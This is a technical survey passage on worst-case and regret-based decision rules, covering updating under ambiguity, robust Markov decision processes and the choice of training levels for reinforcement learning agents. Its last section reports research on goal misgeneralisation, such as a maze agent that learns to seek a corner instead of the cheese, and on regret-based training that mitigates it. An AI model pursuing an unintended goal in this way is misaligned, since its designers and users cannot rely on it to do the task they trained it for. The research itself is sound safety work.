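An agent can adopt the larger set without meaning to. Lim (2026) shows in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* that if all of the agent's priors assign the same probability to any given data, then waiting for the data and applying the worst-case rule to the updated priors amounts to planning with the rectangular set from the start. In Lim's example, a policy had an effect of −2 or 2, with equal probability, in the population that researchers studied. Its effect elsewhere is within 1 of that figure, and the agent is sure that the average effect elsewhere is 0. A study reports the sign of the effect in the first population. Suppose the report is right 90% of the time. Approving the policy whatever the study reports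 has an expected effect of 0 under every prior. But the lowest expected effect is −2.4 after a bad report and 0.8 after a good one, for an average of −0.8.

The first figure is based on average effects elsewhere of −3 and 3 in the two cases, and the second on −1 and 1. No single prior is consistent with both assumptions. Lim proves that this mismatch disappears only if the agent's ambiguity is confined to what the data can't reveal and its beliefs about one distinguishable case don't restrict what it may believe about another. Lim recommends choosing after the data only under that condition, which fails here because the agent believes that the effects average out to 0.

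### Holding to the first plan

The bettor could also plan to name black and stick to that plan, whatever the updated probabilities are. This keeps the known 2/3 chance and the original set of priors. An agent that sticks to its plans also never pays to avoid free information, since it can plan to ignore it. But this approach gives up the idea that only outcomes which are still possible should count, as in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example with the fee, and defenders of resolute choice accept that.

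Hanany and Klibanoff's update rules keep the bettor committed to the plan by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, selected according to the plan and the options that were available. In the two-stage urn, under the rule that keeps the most priors, a bettor who planned to name black keeps those with b of at least 1/3. After "not yellow", black then has a probability between 1/2 and 2/3, and the bettor is content to name it. In the game where yellow pays nothing, the bettor planned to name red and keeps the priors with b of at most 1/3, so black has a probability between 0 and 1/2.

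It might seem that a single updated belief, with red and black equally likely, could serve in both games. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option. Suppose the bettor may also take $60 for certain if the ball isn't yellow. This doesn't change the best plan in either game. But to go through with naming black, the bettor must now give black a probability of at least 0.6, and to go through with naming red, they must give red at least 0.6. No probability does both. Two bettors with the same priors and the same news must therefore end up with different beliefs about the ball because they hold different tickets. This is hard to accept as an account of belief, though it works as a way to keep track of a plan. (Infra-Bayesian agents keep track of it with an offset, which records the value of what can no longer happen.)

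The rules ensure only that the plan the agent chose remains optimal after updating. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no such rule can always preserve the ranking of the rejected options too.

Lim and Park show that anyone who wants to keep following a minimax statistical rule after seeing the data must choose as if updating a least favourable prior. They suggest asking whether that is a reasonable way to act on the data. For the coin with 100 planned tosses, that prior favours nearly fair coins, so a researcher with no reason to expect a nearly fair coin may well want to abandon the rule.

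### Planning around the reversal

An agent that can't bind itself to a plan can still predict what it will do later. At each point it picks "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". The economist Robert Strotz described this approach in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time, and Siniscalchi applies it to ambiguity.

Suppose that before the announcement the bettor may choose a safe option, which pays $50 if the ball is red or black and $100 if it is yellow. Its lowest expected value is $50, when there are no yellow balls. Planning to name black would be worth $67, but the bettor knows that after "not yellow" they would name red, and that plan is worth only $33, so they take the safe option. They avoid the losing trades described above because they would never pay for a ticket that they expected to exchange back. But they give up the plan they like best, and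 would prefer to have red removed from the choices in advance.

Critics often call it paradoxical that an agent using this approach can refuse free information. Siniscalchi replies that the refusal reflects a trade-off between information and commitment, since a bettor who chooses before the announcement is committed to that choice. Information can still be worth having. In the example with the signal, an agent that foresees betting against it expects to win at least 10% of the time, while a fixed guess without the signal might win only 5% of the time. If the agent could commit to following the signal, the information would raise its guaranteed chance of winning from 5% to 90%.

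Lim and Park propose criteria for researchers who plan in this way. The researcher needs probabilities for the possible data, but no prior over the states of the world. For each possible result, the researcher decides what to do using any method they like, such as considering the worst case over a confidence region. They then average the values of these choices, weighted by the probabilities of the data. A development economist, for example, may have a good idea of what studies of cash transfers tend to find without being able to state a prior over everything that could produce those findings.

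The resulting plan is consistent, but Ellsberg's bettor still undervalues a known chance of winning. If the bettor gives yellow a probability of 1/3 and uses the worst case after "not yellow", naming black is worth 1/3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3, and naming red is worth 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. The bettor again plans to name red, and values the known 2/3 chance of winning with black at only 1/3.

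## Robust Markov decision processes: planning against the worst transition model

Ellsberg's two-stage urn is small enough for a bettor to compare every plan. That is rarely possible when an agent has to act many times. A robot with five possible actions in each of 20 situations has about 95 trillion plans that assign one action to each situation. Planning algorithms avoid comparing them all by finding the best action for one situation at a time. But when the agent is guarding against the worst model in a set, this method is reliable only if the set has a particular shape.

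### The model and its robust version

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of planning over many steps. It has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and receives a reward r(s, a, s′). Earlier states and actions make no difference to these probabilities. The value of a policy π is its expected total reward, with discount factor γ:

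V(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

If the agent knows P, some deterministic, stationary policy is best from every starting state. Under such a policy, the current state alone determines the action. Standard algorithms find such a policy quickly.

In a robust MDP, the agent knows only that P belongs to a set M of transition models. It follows the worst-case rule and chooses π to maximise

min over P in M of V(π, P).

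Satia and Lave published the first paper on robust Markov decision processes in 1973. Interest grew after 2005, when Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, gave efficient algorithms for an important class of sets of candidate models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) brings the main results together. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) lists applications including medical decisions, hospital management and energy systems.

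The set M usually comes from data. A planner can include every model whose transition probabilities are within some ε of the observed frequencies, with a smaller ε for transitions observed more often. As with Simeone's confidence regions, if M contains the true model, the chosen policy's value is at least its computed minimum over M.

M contains the true model only if it covers the true transition probabilities for every state and action at once. Suppose there are 50 state-action pairs, each with three possible next states and 100 observations. By Simeone's formula, a radius of 0.16 gives any one pair a 5% chance of error. The simplest way to keep the chance of an error in any of the 50 pairs below 5% is to allow each pair only 0.1%, which raises the radius to 0.21.

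### One unknown probability

An example from Grand-Clément shows how much the guarantee depends on the shape of M. There are three states: a start, a good state G and a bad state B. At the start, action a₁ leads to G with probability p and to B otherwise. Action a₂ does the reverse, leading to G with probability 1 − p. From G or B, the agent always returns to the start. It earns 1 for each visit to G and nothing else. An agent that reached G every time would earn

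γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²),

which is about 4.74 if γ = 0.9.

Suppose first that p is either 0 or 1 and never changes, so one action always works and the other never does. An agent that always takes the same action might earn nothing. The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin on every visit to the start, and earns

½ × γ/(1 − γ²) ≈ 2.37.

An agent that learns can do much better. It tosses a coin on the first visit only. If it reaches G, it repeats that action forever, and if it reaches B, it switches to the other one. It reaches G half the time on the first try and always after that, so it earns

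γ(½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)) ≈ 4.29.

No policy can guarantee more than 4.29. If p were equally likely to be 0 or 1, the first choice would be a guess, so no policy could earn more than 4.29 on average, and a policy's lowest value can't exceed its average.

If p can be any fixed number from 0 to 1, the highest guarantee drops back to 2.37, because p might be ½, and then both actions are equally good and the agent has nothing to learn. The learning policy and constant coin-tossing both guarantee 2.37, so the worst-case rule ranks them equally, even though the learning policy does better whenever p isn't ½. After the first try, the learning policy settles on a₁ with probability p and on a₂ with probability 1 − p, so each later try succeeds with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.8, it earns about 3.06, while coin-tossing still earns 2.37.

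Finally, suppose the two actions have separate unknown probabilities of reaching G. M then includes a model in which both always lead to B, so every policy has a guarantee of 0. The agent can no longer rely on one action being good whenever the other is bad.

| What the agent knows | Highest guarantee (γ = 0.9) | A policy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| The value of p, which is 0 or 1 | 4.74 | Always take the right action |
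| p is 0 or 1 and never changes | 4.29 | Toss a coin once, then learn |
| p is 0 or 1 and may change between visits | 2.37 | Toss a coin on every visit |
| p is between 0 and 1 and never changes | 2.37 | Toss a coin on every visit |
| The two actions have separate unknown probabilities | 0 | Any |

If p may change between visits, the first result is no guide to the next. (This row assumes that p is settled before the agent tosses its coin. If p could depend on the result of the toss, the guarantee would be 0.)

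### Why general sets are hard

In the example above, only one state has unknown probabilities. If the same unknown number affects several states, the best action in one state can depend on what might have happened in another. In a simplified version of another of Grand-Clément's examples, a fair coin puts the agent in state X or state Y, where it acts once. In X it earns 1 − p on average, where p can again be anything from 0 to 1. In Y it can play safe and earn 0, or take a risk and earn 2p − 1 on average.

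If the agent plans to play safe in Y, its expected earnings are ½(1 − p), which may be 0. If it plans to take the risk half the time, they are

½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = ¼,

whatever p is. The risk pays off when p is high, which is when X pays badly. But once the agent finds itself in Y, the earnings from X no longer matter, and the risky action could lose 1. A worst-case agent would then play safe. This is the same kind of reversal as in the two-stage urn, and an algorithm that considers each state separately will miss the better plan.

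For general sets of transition models, even calculating the lowest value of a given policy is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no algorithm can do it quickly in every large case. One proof, by Joel Goh and coauthors, uses the classic puzzle of deciding whether a map of n towns linked by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

The proof turns the map into an MDP with no choices. A traveller starts at home, moves along the roads at random, and earns 1 whenever they are at home. M contains every transition model that uses only these roads and meets one further condition: for each town, the probabilities of moving there from all the towns add up to 1. Under this condition, the traveller takes at most n steps on average to get back home. The value can't be lower than

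1/(1 − γⁿ),

and it equals this number only if the traveller comes home exactly every n steps, which requires a round trip through all the towns. With four towns and γ = 0.9, the number is about 2.91. Anyone who can calculate the lowest value over M can therefore solve the puzzle.

Finding the best policy is also NP-hard in general, even when M has only two members. The problem is easier when only the rewards are unknown, because a policy's value is then a weighted sum of the rewards. Grand-Clément shows that a linear program finds the best policy in this case if the list of possible reward functions is finite. Unknown transition probabilities are harder to handle because they multiply along a path, so the value isn't a weighted sum of them.

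### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

A set M is *s-rectangular* if the transition probabilities at one state place no restriction on those at another, so combining some states' probabilities from one member of M with the remaining states' probabilities from another always gives a member of M. The set is *sa-rectangular* if the same holds for state-action pairs. Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets of priors apply this idea to stages of learning.

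The example with G and B is s-rectangular, because p matters only at the start. It isn't sa-rectangular unless the two actions have separate probabilities. The example with X and Y isn't even s-rectangular, because p affects both states. The travel puzzle isn't s-rectangular either, because the probabilities of moving to a town from different places have to add up to 1.

This helps because standard algorithms can then find the worst case for a fixed stationary policy. Suppose an opponent picks the transition probabilities to make the policy do badly. If M is s-rectangular, the opponent can pick them separately at each state, and so faces an ordinary MDP in which the "actions" are transition probabilities and the rewards have the opposite sign.

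The agent's own problem works similarly. Let v(s) be the highest guarantee available from state s. The agent chooses a lottery π over actions, the opponent chooses the probabilities at s, and from the next state s′ onwards the agent can guarantee v(s′). This gives the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over π, min over P in M of Σₐ π(a) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)].

If M is sa-rectangular, the opponent can make each action as bad as possible without affecting the others. The agent then needs no lotteries, and the equation becomes

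v(s) = max over a, min over P in M of Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)].

In the example, v(G) = 1 + γv(start) and v(B) = γv(start). If the actions share p, the agent tosses a coin and reaches G half the time, so

v(start) = γ[½ + γv(start)],

which gives ½ × γ/(1 − γ²), or 2.37. If the actions have separate probabilities, the worst outcome of both is B. Then v(start) = γ²v(start), and the only solution is 0.

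Robust value iteration solves the equation by starting with any guess for v, such as 0 everywhere, calculating the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in any state. For a given lottery and a given P, the right-hand side multiplies v by γ and averages it with weights that add up to 1, so the results differ by at most γd. Taking the minimum and then the maximum can't widen this gap, so every round multiplies the largest possible error by γ. There is only one solution, because a round leaves any solution unchanged but would have to shrink the gap between two different ones. In the example with shared p and γ = 0.9, a starting guess of 0 is wrong by at most 3.13, and 55 rounds bring the error below 0.01.

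The equation's solution is the best value that any stationary policy can guarantee. An s-rectangular set must also be convex for this to be the best that any policy can guarantee, stationary or not. If p can only be 0 or 1, the set isn't convex. The equation then gives 2.37, but a learning policy can guarantee 4.29.

Least favourable priors explain this. If the set M is convex, as well as s-rectangular and compact, Grand-Clément shows that the minimax theorem holds for stationary policies and single transition models. M then contains a model so unfavourable that even an agent that knew it was the true model couldn't beat the guarantee. In the example, this model has p = ½. If p can only be 0 or 1, the least favourable prior gives the two values equal weight. The result of the first visit is just as uncertain under this prior, but the agent learns p from it.

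The best policy for an s-rectangular set may need to choose actions at random. In one example with two states and γ = ½, the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Grand-Clément points out that random choices can be hard to justify in practice, for instance when the actions are medical treatments.

The rectangularity requirement is hard to avoid. Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct guarantee for all rewards, discount factors and starting points only if the set of all mixtures of M's members is s-rectangular.

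### What rectangularity costs

A planner whose set isn't rectangular can replace it with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Any guarantee over the larger set also holds over the original one, but the highest guarantee may be much lower. In the example with X and Y, allowing p to differ between the two states reduces the highest guarantee from ¼ to 0. In the example with G and B, replacing the s-rectangular set with the sa-rectangular one reduces it from 2.37 to 0.

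The extra caution grows with the number of states. A set built from 50 separate confidence regions includes models in which all 50 estimates are as wrong as their regions allow, each in the direction that hurts the agent most. This is very unlikely if the estimates come from separate samples.

Learning also can't improve the agent's guarantee when the set is convex and s-rectangular, because some stationary policy already achieves the highest one. This is reasonable if the environment may change at every step. Grand-Clément shows that when the opponent can choose new probabilities after seeing the current state, the agent's best guarantee over M is the same as over the smallest s-rectangular set containing M. If the opponent also sees the action first, the same is true of the smallest sa-rectangular set containing M. So, as with the tosses of a coin, rectangular sets suit probabilities that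 may keep changing but are too cautious when the probabilities are fixed.

An s-rectangular set can be less cautious than an sa-rectangular one because it can limit the total error across the actions at each state. Suppose a state has two actions, and the agent estimates that each succeeds with probability 0.7. If each estimate may be up to 0.2 too high, the agent can guarantee a success probability of only 0.5. If the two errors can add up to at most 0.2, the agent can guarantee 0.6 by tossing a coin to choose between the actions. According to Ho and colleagues, s-rectangular sets typically lead to policies that perform better, for example when the sets are estimated from data. But the limit must still be large enough for the set to contain the true model with the desired probability.

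### Sets that link the states

Several researchers have proposed sets that aren't rectangular but still allow efficient planning. Goyal and Grand-Clément, for instance, use a factor model, in which the next-state probabilities for each state and action are a mixture of a few distributions, called factors. The agent knows the weights in each mixture but not the factors. Because states share factors, an unusual factor affects many states at once.

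Planning with these sets is efficient if the reward doesn't depend on the next state. In that case, though, Grand-Clément proves that the highest guarantee is the same as for the smallest sa-rectangular set containing the factor set. Linking the states through factors therefore doesn't by itself make the plan less cautious. Any advantage must come from having few factors to estimate, since data from many states can help estimate each one. It also follows that a factor model can't represent the example with G and B, where the s-rectangular guarantee is 2.37 and the sa-rectangular one is 0.

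If rewards do depend on the next state, calculating a policy's worst case is NP-hard even with one factor, and learning can help again. Grand-Clément's example has two states, and the probability p of moving to the first is the same for every state and action. The agent effectively bets on whether it will stay or move. If γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33. A policy that follows the stationary one for two steps, then bets according to the state it reached after the first step, guarantees −2.66.

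Ho and colleagues also mention the k-rectangular sets of Mannor and colleagues, which allow links between the transition probabilities of different states, and a proposal by Tirinzoni and colleagues that restricts the averages of certain features over the agent's whole path.

### Choosing among policies with the same guarantee

The worst-case rule often leaves ties, as it did between learning and constant coin-tossing. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) propose a way to break them in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Their example is a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't respond to the drone's policy, so it makes sense to care about how the drone performs in conditions other than the worst.

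Under their rule, the agent first keeps only the policies with the highest possible worst-case guarantee, then rejects any that another policy dominates. The policies that remain are *best-effort*, their term for Pareto optimal.

In their example, an agent starts in a state with reward 0 and wants to reach one with reward 1 per step. From the first state, action a₁ succeeds with probability ξ and action a₂ with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. From the second state, the agent falls back half the time. If ξ is 0, neither action ever succeeds, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0. But a₂ is better for every other value of ξ, so only the policy that always takes a₂ is best-effort. For example, if ξ is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the expected discounted reward is about 1.41 for always taking a₁ and about 2.47 for always taking a₂.

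Abate and colleagues prove that a policy meeting both conditions always exists when M is s-rectangular. Their algorithm finds one with a small overhead over standard robust value iteration.

This is a clear improvement when one policy dominates another, but often none does. When the actions leading to G and B have separate unknown probabilities, every stationary policy has a guarantee of 0 and is best-effort, because each action is better under some models. The agent would need weights or another rule, such as regret, to choose between them. The definition also compares only stationary policies, so when p is shared and lies between 0 and 1, it does not compare the coin-tosser with the learning policy that dominates it.

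The robust criterion also selects the policy with the highest guaranteed return, however small the difference. It ranks a policy that guarantees 1.00 and never earns more above one that guarantees 0.99 and usually earns 10.

### Faster planning with s-rectangular sets

S-rectangular sets lead to less cautious policies, but each round of value iteration takes more computation. With an sa-rectangular set, the algorithm finds the worst case for each action separately and picks the best action. With an s-rectangular set, it has to find the best probability distribution over actions against an adversary who can trade off errors in one action against errors in another. Earlier methods used general-purpose commercial solvers for this problem, which was practical mainly for small MDPs.

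Ho and colleagues speed this up for sets that give each state an error budget κ, which limits the sum, over the actions, of the distances between the true and estimated probabilities. Within this budget, the opponent lowers the value of the best action as far as possible. For a given target value, one can compute separately for each action the smallest error that would bring its value down to the target. The opponent can reach the target if these errors add up to at most κ. The value of the state is the lowest target the opponent can reach.

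Lowering the success probabilities of the two actions from their estimates of 0.7 to 0.6 requires an error of 0.1 for each, which uses up the budget of 0.2. Lowering them to 0.55 would require a total error of 0.3, so the answer is 0.6, as before.

Finding the smallest error for a single action is a much simpler problem, and the method depends on how the planner measures distance. Ho and colleagues give exact methods for two common measures, based on absolute and squared differences, and approximate methods for two others, including relative entropy. Their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary MDP planning.

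Derman and colleagues had already found a method that is almost as fast as ordinary planning. But Ho and colleagues note that it lets the opponent use "probabilities" that are negative or don't add up to 1, so its policies can be more cautious than necessary. The new algorithms allow only valid probabilities, and they are fast enough that speed is a much weaker reason to choose an sa-rectangular set when the data support a tighter one.

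## Choosing training environments: minimising the largest regret

Robust planners judge a policy by its lowest value, so one model in which nothing works can make every policy look equally bad. The regret rule avoids this by comparing each policy with the best policy for the same environment. Savage proposed it in 1951, in a review of Wald's book on statistical decisions. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, also credit the economist Jürg Niehans. Since 2020, AI researchers have used the rule to choose the simulated environments in which they train learning programs.

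### Why hopeless environments don't matter

If the agent's actions make no difference in an environment, every policy does as well as the best one and so has a regret of 0.

Under two rainfall models, the farmer's crops are worth 20 and 0 (A), 8 and 8 (B), and 14 and 5 (C). In a third model, drought kills every crop and the farmer loses only the price of the seed, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Adding this model changes the lowest values to 0, −1 and −2, so the worst-case rule switches from B to A because of seed prices in a year when no crop would grow. The largest regrets are still 8, 12 and 6, so the regret rule still picks C.

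Under the original two models, the best lottery is to plant A with probability 3/11 and C otherwise, because the regret is then 48/11, or about 4.36, under both models.

Savage also complained that the worst-case rule can make evidence useless. Suppose an old drug works half the time, a new one works with unknown probability p, and a doctor has seen one patient try the new drug. If the doctor uses the new drug only when that patient recovered, the chance of success is p² + (1 − p)/2, which falls to about 0.44 when p is 0.25. Always using the old drug guarantees a 0.5 chance of success, so the worst-case rule selects it whatever happened to that patient, and would still select it whatever happened to a thousand patients. But always using the old drug has a regret of 0.5 if p is 1, while following the single result has a regret of at most 0.0625. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems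 with Partial Identification* (2023) repeats Savage's criticism for cases where even unlimited data wouldn't settle how well a treatment works. It also proves that every decision rule is Pareto optimal in those cases, so Pareto optimality can't narrow the choice.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) partly answer this objection to the worst-case rule. They show that the rule's standard axioms require an agent to consider the worst state only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If some states always give lower payoffs than all the others, the axioms allow the agent to ignore them.

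Halpern and Leung's main example concerns a robot that has dropped a box of 1,000 cupcakes and broken either one or ten. Delivering them is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new ones is worth 0. The robot can also open the box and count before deciding, which lowers the payoff by 4,999. Under the worst-case rule, the robot goes back for new ones. Under the regret rule, it counts, because counting has a regret of 4,999 in either case and the other two options can each have a regret of 10,000. A robot that averaged over the two cases would count only if its probability for one broken cupcake were between 0.4999 and 0.5001.

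Halpern and Leung also let the robot learn. Suppose a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. Updating each hypothesis separately changes nothing, because each fixes the number of broken cupcakes. They therefore multiply each hypothesis's regrets by a weight that reflects how probable the evidence is under that hypothesis. The report has a probability of 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the second hypothesis gets a weight of about 0.39 relative to the first. The weighted regret of delivering is about 3,900, less than the 4,999 for counting, so the robot delivers.

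### Dependence on the menu

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that the rule's result can depend on options that aren't chosen, as when crop B sold out. Adding an option can also change the result. Suppose the farmer can also plant crop D, worth 0 under the first rainfall model and 20 under the second (leaving out the drought).

| Crop | Value in μ₁ | Value in μ₂ | Largest regret without D | Largest regret with D |
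|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 14 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| D | 0 | 20 | – | 20 |

D raises the best possible result under the second model from 8 to 20, which adds 12 to the regret of every other crop there. The farmer switches from C to B and doesn't plant D. (With lotteries, the farmer would toss a fair coin between A and D, for a largest regret of 10. That is less puzzling, because the farmer now uses the new crop.)

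The worst-case rule doesn't have this problem, but it violates a condition that the regret rule satisfies. Suppose the farmer must choose between B and C, and a coin toss may then replace the chosen crop with D. The replacement is equally likely for either crop, so it arguably shouldn't affect the choice. The regret rule picks C with or without the toss, since the toss halves both regrets. The worst-case rule picks B without the toss but switches to C with it, because B is then worth 4 and 14 on average, while C is worth 7 and 12.5.

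Takashi Hayashi and Jörg Stoye have each given axioms for the regret rule. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) brings several versions together and extends one to choices that include lotteries. It defines ambiguity in terms of behaviour, using menu dependence, which means that adding a new option can change how an agent ranks the old ones. An agent with a single prior never changes its ranking this way, so on this approach an agent that does so lacks definite probabilities.

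Some menu dependence is sensible because a menu can carry information. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon instead of steak, then hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs. The diner dislikes both but switches to steak, since a restaurant that offers such dishes probably cooks steak well. This reasoning doesn't apply to the farmer, because adding D gives no evidence about which rainfall model is right.

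Savage defended the rule as suited to groups whose members hold different opinions, and this defence fits the farm better. Suppose two partners own the farm, and each is sure of a different rainfall model. Without D, planting C gives the first partner a regret of 6 and the second a regret of 3, by their own estimates. Once D is on sale, the second partner's regret from C rises to 15, and B is a fairer compromise because it gives each of them a regret of 12. But a single agent has no partners to treat fairly, so the objection still counts against the rule in that case.

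### Letting a program pick the levels

Developers often train reinforcement learning agents in a simulator that can produce a huge number of *levels*, such as mazes with different walls, and they have to decide which levels the agent practises on. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that choosing levels amounts to choosing a decision rule. Picking levels at random, known as domain randomisation, trains the agent to follow the averaging rule with equal weights. If a second program picks the levels where the agent scores lowest, the agent learns to follow the worst-case rule. But that program soon learns to wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from an impossible maze.

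Unsupervised environment design is the general name for having a program generate the training levels. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, generates levels with high regret. To measure regret exactly, one would need the best policy for every level, so PAIRED estimates it by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the main one, the protagonist. Both attempt each level several times, and the estimate is

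highest score of the antagonist − average score of the protagonist.

The level generator and the antagonist both receive the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's as their reward, and the protagonist receives the negative of that difference. If the goal is walled off, both agents score 0 and the generator gets no reward. Its reward is highest on levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If faster solutions score higher, the easiest of these levels give the generator the most reward, so the difficulty rises gradually as the protagonist improves.

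Suppose training reaches an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its behaviour. The proof treats the generator and the antagonist as one player who picks a level and a policy for it. That player's best reply to the protagonist is the level with the highest regret, together with the best policy there. This player's gain is the protagonist's loss, so by the minimax theorem the protagonist's policy minimises the largest regret. The levels the generator picks then act as a least favourable prior, as in Wald's games against nature.

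The proof requires the generator and the antagonist to find their best joint response to the protagonist, but PAIRED trains them separately, and training may not converge. If it reaches an equilibrium without this coordination, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, but this is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on mazes the agents hadn't seen, giving each of five trained agents 10 attempts. PAIRED agents solved a large labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained on the worst case solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. In a simulation of a hopping robot, the worst-case generator learned to push the robot so hard that the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED kept the task possible.

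They also prove that if outcomes divide clearly into success and failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, the regret rule picks a policy that does so. In their example, one policy scores 75 in every level and five others average 80 but sometimes fail. Averaging never picks the safe policy, whatever the weights on the levels, but the regret rule does. However, this relies on ruling out random choices between policies. Choosing among the five others at random gives an expected score of 80 in every level, so its regret is always 5 lower than the safe policy's.

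### Better levels and better estimates

Later methods mostly dropped the learned generator. Robust prioritised level replay, which Minqi Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, generates levels at random, estimates the agent's regret on each, stores those with the highest estimates, and trains the agent on them. ACCEL, from 2022, also creates new levels by making small edits to stored ones. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) improved PAIRED's performance to a level comparable with these methods, partly by rewarding its agents and generator for behaving less predictably.

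Without an antagonist, these methods need another estimate of the best possible score. A common choice is the highest score the agent has achieved on the level, which is too low if the agent has never done well there. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds that the usual estimates are poor at producing challenging levels, and gets better results by averaging estimates from every step of an attempt instead of using only the starting point. Other methods don't use regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) picks levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always, because it can still learn from them. Whichever measure is used, the choice of levels both depends on the agent's progress and affects it. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the learning problem therefore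 keeps shifting during training.

### When the largest regret can't fall

An agent can have high regret even when it has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching it scores 1, and choosing the wrong side scores −1. The agent can do no better than guess at random, which gives it an average score of 0 and a regret of 1 in each maze. Suppose the simulator also contains ordinary mazes, which score 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Their regret can never exceed 0.9, so a generator that maximises regret will show the agent only T-mazes. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze has a largest regret of 1, the lowest possible, so by the regret rule it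 is as good as an agent that guesses in the T-mazes and solves every ordinary maze.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains in rounds. Once the largest regret stops falling, it fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the generator has been picking. It then removes levels that look the same to the agent and minimises the largest regret over the rest. In theory, each round keeps the original guarantee and can't raise the largest regret on the remaining levels. The best-effort approach to robust planning breaks ties similarly, by discarding policies that others dominate.

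In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, scoring 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. In some levels, the agent couldn't see which lever was correct, and the scores were ten times larger. Random guessing in these hidden levels has a regret of almost 20, while the regret in the visible levels is at most 2. Agents trained by level replay therefore practised almost entirely on the hidden levels and performed badly when they could see the answer. ReMiDi agents got all the visible levels right and did as well as the level replay agents on the hidden ones. In a simulated walking task with a similar problem, a four-legged robot averaged −50 with level replay and 257 with ReMiDi.

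Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause the problem, and gave both methods the exact regret. They say the problem has rarely been serious in standard benchmarks, where one policy can often do well on every level and inaccurate regret estimates keep the generator from repeatedly choosing the same few. Better estimates could therefore make the problem more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which observations each level can produce, which may be impractical in a complex simulator.

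### Rare levels and the wrong goal

A learner can score well in training while pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. AI researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the learner stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to go to that corner and ignore cheese elsewhere.

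Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compared averaging with the regret rule in such cases. Scale scores to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals conflict. A policy that does its best everywhere else loses at most α on average, even if it scores nothing in the conflicting levels. If training stops within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it may therefore produce a policy that follows the wrong goal. With ε = 0.02, cheese outside the corner in 1% of levels isn't enough to rule this out. (The theorem shows only that such a policy can pass, not that training will find it.)

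Under the regret rule, the frequency of the conflicting levels doesn't matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy can see the whole level, so some policy has zero regret everywhere, and the lowest possible value of the largest regret is zero. Training that gets within ε of this minimum therefore produces a policy with a regret of at most ε in every level. Its average shortfall is then at most ε, however the mix of levels changes after training. But being within 0.02 of the best in every level is a much stricter target than being within 0.02 on average, so much of the difficulty lies in training a policy that meets it.

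They trained agents in three kinds of maze, with α from 0 to 10% (and 100% for comparison), and tested them on 256 conflicting levels. In one kind the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Chests outnumbered keys in most training levels, so collecting every key was useful there, but the test levels had 10 keys and only 3 chests.

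Agents trained on random levels followed the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes until α reached about 10%. In the dish mazes, an α of 1% was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner mazes at 1%. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, did well in all three kinds of maze at every positive α tested, down to 1 in 100,000. However, it used a separate algorithm that solved each maze to find the highest possible score, which most developers wouldn't have.

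With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels in the key mazes. An agent rarely gets a high score by luck when there are only three chests, so using its best past score to estimate regret made the regret look small in the levels that mattered most. The weaker methods also still struggled when conflicting levels were rare, because level replay can't store such a level until the random generator produces one. When the generator produced none, ACCEL could still prevent the failure, but only if its edits could create them.

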